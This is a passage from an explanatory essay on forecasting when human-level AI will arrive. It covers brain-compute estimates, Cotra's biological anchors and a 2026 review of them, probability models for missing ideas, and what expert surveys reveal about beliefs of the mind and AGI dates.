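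Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling up from those gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may do a lot of unnecessary computation.

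If Carlsmith is right, a single H100 chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could probably run a program as capable as a person, but nobody knows how to write that program. He stresses this, and adds that training a program instead of writing it takes far more compute than running it.

### From the brain to a training run

His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that larger amount in a 2020 draft report, and warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". She forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a definition by effects instead of abilities, although such an AI would probably have to be about as intelligent as a person. Scott Alexander goes through her main calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on his blog:

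1. Start with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and multiply by ten in case AI uses compute less efficiently.
2. Assume that each of the network's adjustable connections accounts for about 10 of those 10¹⁶ operations. The network then has 10¹⁵ connections, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the largest OpenAI model of the time.
3. Extrapolate from past training runs. Training a network of that size takes about *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP, where *H* is the *effective horizon* in seconds.

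The effective horizon is how long it takes to find out whether the AI did something well. It is about a second for a slot machine and could be ten years for founding a company. (METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task takes a person.) Nobody knew which value of *H* to use, because a long task may or may not break down into short ones. Someone who can write good sentences might be able to write a good book by stringing them together, or might have to learn by writing whole books and seeing how they turn out.

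Cotra therefore used three ranges for *H*, and added three anchors that start from other facts about biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives these central estimates:

| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15–20% |
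| Genome | A network with as many connections as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI reports that Cotra gave the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, while Astral Codex Ten reports the reverse. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low, which is roughly where the missing-ingredient view enters her forecast.

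Some of these figures are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP/s each, which assumes that every animal's brain does as little computation as a tiny worm's. For the lifetime anchor, multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the 10⁹ seconds in 32 years gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's figure is much higher, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than nature's versions, and partly because a low figure would imply that someone should already have built transformative AI.

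To turn FLOP into a date, she needed three more rates. She assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3 years, and that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years. Take the medium-horizon anchor. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, far more than all the money in the world. By 2025 cheaper compute and better algorithms would each have cut the cost by a factor of four, to about $1.9 × 10¹⁶. That is 19 million times the $1 billion a developer would spend, a gap of 24.2 doublings. After 2025 the cost halves 0.8 times a year and spending doubles 0.5 times a year, so the gap closes after

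24.2 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 19 years,

or in 2044. By then spending would be over $600 billion. Cotra capped it at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which pushes the date back slightly. After combining all the anchors, she gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

At these rates, a tenfold error in the compute required moves the date by only 2.6 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, or about 33 years. So people who accept this method can disagree about the brain and still get fairly similar dates, as long as compute keeps growing and they agree on how fast it grows.

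### A simpler version

Someone who regards the brain as an ordinary learning machine can skip most of these steps. On one model, an animal's intelligence depends mainly on how much computation its brain does while it learns, and an AI's on how much computation its training uses. By this measure, a honeybee's brain does about 10¹⁷ operations, a raven's 2 × 10²² and a person's 10²⁵. If the growth of training runs is extrapolated from 2022, AI would match people between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, one forecaster used the model to estimate about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

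The model ranks animals in a sensible order, but compute alone can't explain intelligence. The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum had done about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by 2022, thousands of times the figure for a person, without learning anything. The model therefore applies only to systems that learn flexibly and efficiently, and critics of LLMs deny that LLMs do. Training GPT-4 also took about twice as much computation as the model's threshold, and GPT-4 wasn't AGI. This doesn't refute the model, because an estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But each larger LLM that still isn't AGI makes it more likely that the brain does something better than LLMs do.

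### Does this leave out the algorithm?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, rejects the whole method of calculating dates from the brain. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. We can graph only the first. He compares the method to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

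Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

Cotra would reply that she allowed for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that researchers will switch to a different approach rather than make the one she imagined more efficient. He argues that if better algorithms only reduced the compute needed at a steady rate, someone with the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level using 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train a network with more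 than a few layers.

People who hold the undiscovered-principle view will like this argument, but it doesn't necessarily imply a later date. Yudkowsky thinks knowledge mostly accumulates, so the compute required keeps falling and estimates based on today's methods will usually be too high. He expected AGI before Cotra's median for that reason. Someone who thinks big ideas are rare can accept all of his criticism and still conclude that enough compute will exist long before anyone knows how to build AGI with it.

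Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned the report, answers them in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He concedes that AI may need breakthroughs, but argues that Cotra's forecast would be too early only if researchers were unable to make them in several decades, even with plenty of money and compute and a known weakness to work on. He admits that training might also fail because nobody finds a way to give an AI millions of attempts at something like a scientific discovery. In a follow-up for sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

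### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Alexander revisits Cotra's forecast. He thinks the unusual parts of her method held up well. Progress came from bigger training runs, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were about right. The main mistake was in a number that had attracted little attention, the yearly increase in how effective better algorithms make compute. She expected about 30%, and the actual figure was about 200%.

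Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. She then lowered the rate, because she expected slower progress on a harder and less well-defined goal. But according to Alexander, later research suggested that harder tasks leave more room for progress, because researchers have already found most of the improvements on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

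With the other inputs, she and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected *effective compute* (the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. According to Alexander, AGI in her model needs about twelve factors of ten more effective compute than GPT-3. Starting from 2020, that takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate, so this rough calculation moves the date from 2042 to 2032. When John Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's full model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

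The choice of anchor made much less difference. Alexander reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. His own test in 2022 shows how easy it was to miss the input that mattered, the speed of algorithmic progress. He changed the weights, cut the spending cap by a factor of ten and slowed GDP growth, and Cotra's median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every 18 months, but offset much of the effect by assuming that chip prices would fall more slowly. The actual doubling time was between seven and eight months.

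Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, saw the problem before most people. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, and he criticised her model for using single values for very uncertain rates. Her model put the chance of AGI arriving as soon as forecasters now typically expect below 10%.

However, AGI hasn't arrived, so Alexander can't compare the corrected model's forecast with the actual date. He compares it with what forecasters believe in 2026, and many of them got their dates by extrapolating the same trends. The review shows that Cotra's estimate of growth was wrong but leaves open whether her finish line was right. Some newer models don't use the brain to set the finish line. The original model from AI Futures Project, for example, used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an automated coder requires.

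The earlier date also weakens Karnofsky's answer to people who think an idea is missing. A large, well-funded field is more likely to go four years without finding that idea than thirty. If the compute will be ready around 2030, the date of AGI depends much more on whether new discoveries are still needed and how long they take.

### Waiting for one idea or several

Suppose AGI needs one idea, which is as likely to turn up next year as in any later year if nobody has found it by then. The *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in the next short interval given that it hasn't happened yet, is then constant. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of having the idea within *t* years is

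1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

If the average wait is 10 years, the wait has a 63% chance of ending within 10 years. The median wait is shorter, about 7 years, because a few very long waits raise the average.

If AGI needs *k* such ideas and work on each can begin only after the one before, the total wait follows an *Erlang distribution*. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed it while studying telephone traffic. If *x* is *t*/*m*, the chance of having all *k* ideas within *t* years is

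1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

The sum in brackets covers the ways of still being short, with no ideas so far, or one, and so on up to *k* − 1. For an average of 10 years per idea, the formula gives:

| Ideas missing | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% | 56% |

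If three ideas are missing instead of one, the average wait triples, but the chance of AGI within 10 years falls to about an eighth. So people like Benson-Tilsen, who expect AGI to need several ideas in sequence, can be very confident that it won't come soon without claiming to know when it will.

That confidence depends on the ideas having to come in order. If different teams could look for three ideas at once, each with the same average wait of 10 years, the chance of finding all three within 10 years would be 0.63³, or 25%, instead of 8%. Whether teams can do this depends partly on whether anyone can specify what is missing. LeCun, Patel and Marcus name different gaps, and researchers can work on all of them at the same time, but nobody can start looking for an idea that makes sense only after another has been discovered.

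The hazard rate may not stay constant either. If more researchers, or AI that helps them, cut the average wait for each idea from 10 years to 5, the chance of finding three ideas in sequence within 10 years rises from 8% to 32%. Longer sequences gain more from faster research, so a forecaster who believes many ideas are missing should care a lot about whether AI can help find them.

### Lindy's rule

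These calculations need an average wait, and there have been too few big ideas in AI to estimate one reliably. Alexander avoids this problem in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* by using *Lindy's rule*, according to which we should expect something to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next is

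*a* / (*a* + *t*).

To see why, imagine today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so we are equally likely to be at any fraction of the way through it. The next advance is more than *t* years away only if the gap is longer than *a* + *t* years, which means we are less than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the way through. The probability of that is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The astrophysicist Richard Gott published an argument of this kind in 1993.

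The transformer appeared in 2017, so in 2026 *a* is 9. The chance of waiting more than 9 years for another advance of that size is 9/18, so the median wait is 9 years. The chance of waiting more than 3 years is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance of such an advance within 3 years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, *a* is 16. The median wait is then 16 years, with a 25% chance of an advance within about 5 years.

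Alexander points out that people who believe in LLMs also expect AGI in about 3 to 5 years. But they think AGI will *probably* arrive in that time, while his calculation gives it a 25% chance. His calculation does show that needing a new paradigm doesn't rule out AGI this decade. The need still affects the forecast, though, because the same rule gives a 25% chance that another advance like the transformer will take more than 27 years.

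The result depends mostly on which past advance the forecaster picks. Alexander uses the transformer and deep learning, but the same rule works for any item on his list:

| AGI needs an advance as big as | Median wait from 2026 | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before they answer (2024) | 2 years | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 38% |
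| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 14% |

The top of this table applies to someone who thinks LLMs need only a better memory, and the bottom applies to someone who thinks the field has pursued the wrong approach for decades. The rule converts their beliefs about the mind into dates, but it doesn't help in choosing between the rows.

The rule also works badly just after an advance. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, Lindy's rule gave an 89% chance of another advance as big by 2026, and on Alexander's account there hasn't been one. One failure isn't strong evidence against the rule, which is reliable only on average over all the moments when someone might apply it. But people tend to ask when the next breakthrough will come while AI is in the news, often because something has just happened. At those times *a* is small, so the rule predicts another breakthrough very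 soon.

Alexander argues that even if later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones, the number of researchers also grows, which in practice keeps the gaps between ideas roughly constant. He thinks AI research is doing better than that because its workforce has grown unusually fast and may soon include AI itself, so he treats Lindy's rule as an upper limit on the wait. This argument assumes that more people produce more ideas, which Benson-Tilsen denies for the biggest ideas.

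Developers might also take years to make full use of a discovery, since five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that they spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have. If he is wrong and the delay is three years, the chance of AGI within 10 years of 2026 falls only from 53% to 44%.

A bigger problem is that the next advance might not be the one AGI needs. The transformer was an enormous advance, but on the view Alexander grants for the sake of argument, it didn't supply the missing idea. If the next advance of that size has an even chance of supplying it, the 10-year figure drops from 53% to about 26%, plus a little because two advances could happen in that time.

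Finally, Alexander suggests that forecasters can ignore new paradigms and extrapolate from LLMs. He argues that companies have no reason to switch while scaling works, and that if it stops working, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals until one works. Progress will then continue at about the old rate. This assumes that someone has already proposed the right idea. LeCun would accept that assumption, since he thinks he has proposed it, but people who think the principle is still undiscovered would reject it.

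### Combining the views

Few people are certain of one view. A *mixture forecast* averages what several hypotheses imply about dates, weighting each by its probability. For any year, the chance of AGI by then is

*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *wₙPₙ*,

where each *w* is the probability of a hypothesis and each *P* is the chance of AGI by that year if the hypothesis is true.

Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, who agree about what would happen under each of four hypotheses and disagree only about how likely the hypotheses are:

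| Hypothesis | How long AGI takes | Chance within 10 years | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | Constant hazard, median 5 years | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| One idea is missing | Lindy's rule, *a* = 9 | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| Three ideas are missing | In sequence, averaging 10 years each | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| No program can do it | Never | 0% | 5% | 20% |

Anna's chance of AGI within 10 years is

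0.40 × 75% + 0.40 × 53% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 52%.

Ben's is

0.10 × 75% + 0.30 × 53% + 0.40 × 8% + 0.20 × 0% ≈ 27%.

Anna's median is about 9 years away and Ben's is 25. An argument about METR's latest measurements would mostly concern the first row and would hardly affect Ben's forecast. If both decided that present methods would take a median of 4 years instead of 5, Anna's figure for 10 years would rise by about 3 percentage points and Ben's by less than 1. If Ben moved 10 points of weight from the third row to the first, his figure would rise by nearly 7 points. New evidence can also change the weights, which is a separate calculation.

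Ben still gives AGI about an 11% chance of arriving within 3 years, and almost all of that comes from the hypotheses in the first two rows, which he considers less likely. So a forecaster can believe that AGI is probably decades away and still have good reason to prepare for it now.

### Forecasts with no median

Ben's 20% on "never" pushes back his median and lowers his chance of AGI by any given date. For him, AGI can arrive only in the 80% of cases where a program can do it, so the chance of AGI in those cases has to reach 62.5% before his total reaches 50%, which takes 25 years. If he left out the fourth row and scaled up the others, his median would be about 18 years.

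The effect grows quickly as the weight on "never" approaches 50%. Suppose someone thinks AGI either needs one idea, with the wait following Lindy's rule and *a* at 9, or is impossible. Her median is 9 years with no weight on "never", 15 years with 20%, and 90 years with 45%. At 50% she has no median, because her chance of AGI approaches 50% but never reaches it. A small change of opinion about whether the mind is a computation can move her median by decades or remove it. It has little effect on her short-term forecast, since going from 45% to 50% on "never" lowers her chance of AGI within 10 years only from 29% to 26%.

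An average date is even less useful. Any weight on "never" makes the average wait infinite. Lindy's rule does too, even without that weight, because it gives very long waits so much probability. Some forecasters give a median that assumes AGI arrives eventually. This always produces a date, but it leaves out the people who think no program can achieve AGI, and the weight everyone else gives to that view. Ben's median is 18 years if he assumes AGI will arrive and 25 if he doesn't.

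## Do experts' beliefs about the mind go with later dates?

Anna and Ben, the invented forecasters, disagreed about dates only because they disagreed about what the mind needs. If real experts are like them, those who think machines lack something should forecast AGI later than those who don't. To test this, a survey has to ask each expert about both the mind and the date. Most surveys of experts ask about only one, and the survey that came closest to asking about both found no link between the answers.

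### Doubts about scaling

The most quoted result comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted of its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun.

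LeCun would presumably have given that answer, but so would Benson-Tilsen, who thinks several ideas are missing, and Penrose, who thinks no program will ever be enough. Someone who expects a modest change in training methods to produce AGI in three years could have given it too. The question doesn't distinguish between these views or ask for a date. It also isn't specifically about LLMs, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, suggests that it is. "Current approaches" meant those of early 2025 at the latest, when the first reasoning models were only months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether such models counted as scaling or as a departure from it.

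Two other results are more directly about views of the mind. In one, 62% of respondents said that symbolic techniques, the kind Marcus favours, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. In the other, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. So about 160 people, a third of the whole sample, gave the first answer, and about 110 gave the second. AAAI acknowledges that people who care about robots are more likely to answer questions about them.

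These beliefs don't have to go with a late date. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI presents the view that intelligence emerges only when a body interacts with a real environment, but also says that researchers have so far found no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied machines that perform at a human level.

### Asking the same people both questions

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about methods and then about dates. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied.

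The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Some of the options correspond roughly to views of the mind:

| Option | Share who ticked it | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% | Wrong architecture |
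| Faster computing hardware | 37% | Scaling |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% | Scaling |
| Embodied systems | 35% | Wrong architecture, or Dreyfus's |
| Methods that are currently completely unknown | 33% | Undiscovered principle |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% | Non-computational ingredient |

Müller and Bostrom looked at whether the approaches people selected were related to the dates they gave, for example whether those who selected embodied systems gave later dates. They found no relevant correlation.

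This is the best evidence available against a strong link, but it is weak. Ticking an approach as helpful isn't the same as believing that machines can't do without it, and someone could tick both faster hardware and unknown methods. The sample was also too small to reveal a moderate effect. The years that people gave for a 50% chance had a standard deviation of 153 years, because a few people chose dates centuries away. About 55 people ticked unknown methods and about 115 didn't, so the difference between the two groups' average dates would have a standard error of

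153 × √(1/55 + 1/115) ≈ 25 years.

A real difference of 30 years could therefore have been mistaken for chance. Comparing medians would reduce the influence of the extreme dates, but Müller and Bostrom don't say which test they used.

About 30 respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only 7 answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. So at least 23 people who apparently thought the goal was hopeless either gave a year or skipped the question. Perhaps they meant only that every method might fail. If so, the option is a poor measure of the belief that no program could do what a mind does.

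An earlier poll has a similar puzzle. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that gave AI its name, the organisers asked the audience when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said never and another 50 said in more than 50 years. They also asked when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 people said never. If everyone who answered the second question had also answered the first, at least 22 people thought we would learn enough to simulate thought but machines would never simulate all of intelligence. They may have counted emotion or consciousness as part of intelligence. The published totals don't show who they were or how they reconciled the two answers.

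### An 80% chance and a date of 2050

Doubt about whether AGI will ever arrive is the part of a forecast most likely to reflect a belief about the mind, and surveys often remove it before they report a date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts two questions about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that does two things:

1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
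2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

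It is easy to read the experts' answers as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the 50% applies only within the 80% of cases where AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

Assuming that AGI arrives, the experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are 20% and 60%. As with Ben, the panel's overall chance reaches 50% when its conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This puts the panel's unconditional median in the late 2050s, seven or eight years after the headline date.

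This is approximate, because the median of a product isn't always the product of the medians. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century but, if it does, only a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. A second gives 80% and 50%, and a third gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The medians multiply correctly if the experts most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, which seems more likely.

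The remaining 20% also includes AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that costs too much to run, and the possibility that panelists won't agree about what they are looking at, so it doesn't measure belief in a non-computational ingredient. A critic raised a related problem about a different question in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel. That question asked what share of panelists will choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the critic doubted that the answers were probabilities. Someone who expects the panel to split 70–30 and someone who is 70% sure of a unanimous vote could both answer 70%.

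In other ways, other surveys also remove doubt about whether human-level AI will ever arrive. Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their averages. This hardly affects their median of 2040 for a 50% chance, but 28 people answered "never" when asked for the year with a 90% chance, so the median of 2075 for that question describes only the people who named a year. For a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues turned each person's answers into a smooth curve that always reaches 100% eventually. They point out that this doesn't strictly represent the views of people who think human-level AI may never arrive.

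### How the wording changes the date

Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers to name the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and asked others how likely it was within 10, 20 or 50 years. Although nothing about the mind differed between the two versions of the question, the researchers who named years gave timelines that were 57% shorter, which would reduce a 40-year wait to 17 years.

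The researchers also found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave timelines about half as long as those who took it in North America. When the analysis included features of the survey too, only the wording had a significant effect. The researchers don't report testing any belief about intelligence, so such beliefs might explain some of the remaining variation.

AI Impacts, a research group that runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, used both versions of the question in 2023, with nearly 2,800 respondents. It also asked about two goals. *High-level machine intelligence* is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. *Full automation of labor* is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second goal should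 come no later than the first. But the median forecast was 2047 for the first goal and 2116 for the second, 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but the definition requires only that someone *could* build the machines. (In one passage they describe the 2047 date using Müller and Bostrom's definition, a much lower bar that covers only most professions and a typical worker.) Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or a judge and think of what a machine would get wrong, while "task" makes them picture something small and well defined. If so, the same researcher might seem to believe in a missing ingredient when asked about occupations and to support scaling when asked about tasks.

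The dates are also unstable over time. In 2022, AI Impacts found a median date of 2060 for AI that can do every task, 13 years later than in its 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. It seems more likely that ChatGPT impressed researchers than that thousands of them changed their theory of the mind within a year.

### Who answers

Someone who thinks that talk of human-level AI is confused may not want to give a date for it. Hubert Dreyfus had given a keynote at the philosophy conference whose participants Müller and Bostrom surveyed, and when they wrote to him he replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." His answer would have been among the most useful in the survey, because few people had a clearer view of what machines lack.

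Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three of them answered. Two gave earlier dates than were typical of their group, and the third gave a date earlier than the group's average but much later than its median. These answers don't support the worry that sceptics had chosen not to reply, but three are too few to rule it out.

The groups also replied at very different rates. Participants in the AGI conferences, who had already decided that the field should aim for general intelligence, had the highest rate, 65%, and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their median was 2040, the same as the whole survey's, while the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The philosophers' conference attracted many critics of large claims about AI, but the people there who replied had a median of 2048, two years earlier than that of the most-cited AI researchers. Either the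 philosophers' doubts didn't affect their dates much, or those with the strongest doubts declined to reply, as Dreyfus did.

At the other extreme, a group that already expected AGI early ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 that anyone could take. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the participants' median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right, so their date may be more accurate than those from larger surveys. But most people who fill in such a survey already follow the subject closely.

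Selection can also hide a real link. Researchers who believe that no program could ever think are unlikely to attend machine learning conferences. If nearly everyone in a sample believes that the brain is some kind of computer, the sample can't show how much that belief affects their forecasts.

### Asking about brains and consciousness

In surveys, neuroscientists and philosophers have answered more direct questions about the mind. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. The median neuroscientist gave about a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median predicted date for the first emulation of a human brain was around 2125,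 compared with about 2045 for a tiny worm and 2065 for a mouse.

The 2125 date applies only to brain emulation, and people working on LLMs don't have to wait for that, so the date isn't strong support for late AGI. The 40% is also hard to interpret as a view of the mind, because a neuroscientist could be certain that the brain is a computer and still doubt that preserved tissue retains everything an emulation needs.

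In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the researchers Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts from fields including philosophy, AI research and forecasting about *digital minds*, which are computer systems that have subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100.

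These experts mostly reject the idea that experience requires something a computer can't have, though people who think digital minds are impossible seldom become experts on them. Their answers also concern experience rather than ability. Seth could think digital minds very unlikely and still expect a machine to do all intellectual work by 2030. Someone else could think consciousness is a fairly simple computation and AGI is much harder. A survey that used belief in digital minds to measure belief in a missing ingredient of *intelligence* would misclassify both.

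### Why the averages can't settle it

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks people directly whether a computer could have everything intelligence needs and compares each person's answer with their date for AGI. Three-quarters of AAAI's respondents doubt that scaling is enough, and AI Impacts' respondents have a median date of 2047. Because these results come from separate surveys, they don't show whether doubts about scaling explain why the median isn't much earlier.

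Suppose for simplicity that both results describe the same 100 researchers. Then 76 of them doubt scaling and 24 don't, and 50 give dates before 2047 and 50 give later ones. If all 24 supporters of scaling are in the early half, all 50 researchers in the late half doubt scaling, compared with 26 of the 50 in the early half. If all 24 are in the late half, the numbers are reversed. The published figures fit both cases and everything in between, so they establish only that at least 26 of the 100 would doubt scaling and still expect AGI before 2047, as Byrnes probably does.

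Averages can also hide changes in people's views. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of researchers in 2019 and found a median forecast of 2060, close to the 2058 median among the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed in 2016. But they also resurveyed 49 of the original respondents, whose median had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this shift could be chance. It still shows how a field's median can stay the same while its members change their minds, if newcomers forecast earlier dates than existing members.

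The Forecasting Research Institute may already have the data for a proper test. In the same 2026 survey, it asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary includes the dates but not whether panelists who named a particular obstacle chose later ones. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' written explanations for their forecasts. They found that about half of the variation in forecasts, across all their questions, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Views of the mind could contribute to both, as they do for Anna and Ben.

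If researchers found that people who believe in a missing ingredient give later dates, they would still have to work out which belief came first. Someone might expect AGI late because she thinks the mind contains something undiscovered. Or she might have watched AI disappoint people for 30 years and concluded that something must be missing. Researchers could help separate these explanations by surveying the same people again after a surprising AI result, to see whether their dates or their views of the mind change first.

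## How have past claims about what machines lack fared?

Unlike surveys, old predictions give some evidence of which views of the mind lead to accurate forecasts, because many of their deadlines have passed. Critics have been naming things that machines lack since at least the 1960s, and optimists have been predicting early dates for human-level AI for even longer, but neither group has a good record.

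To grade such claims fairly, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) restates each one in a form that observations could contradict, then looks for unstated assumptions. It judges each claim by what people knew at the time, because failures look obvious in hindsight.

### Dreyfus and chess

Dreyfus first attacked AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He thought that decent chess programs were a long way off and that computers couldn't cope with the ambiguity of ordinary language, which people resolve from context, mostly without noticing. He was an outsider contradicting the leading experts, so people had little reason to believe him. Armstrong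 and colleagues nevertheless conclude that he was often right, and for the right reasons.

Dreyfus's record on chess is mixed. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus was right to doubt them, since no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. But in 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat Dreyfus and competed in amateur tournaments, so whether decent chess was a long way off in 1965 depends on the standard of play required.

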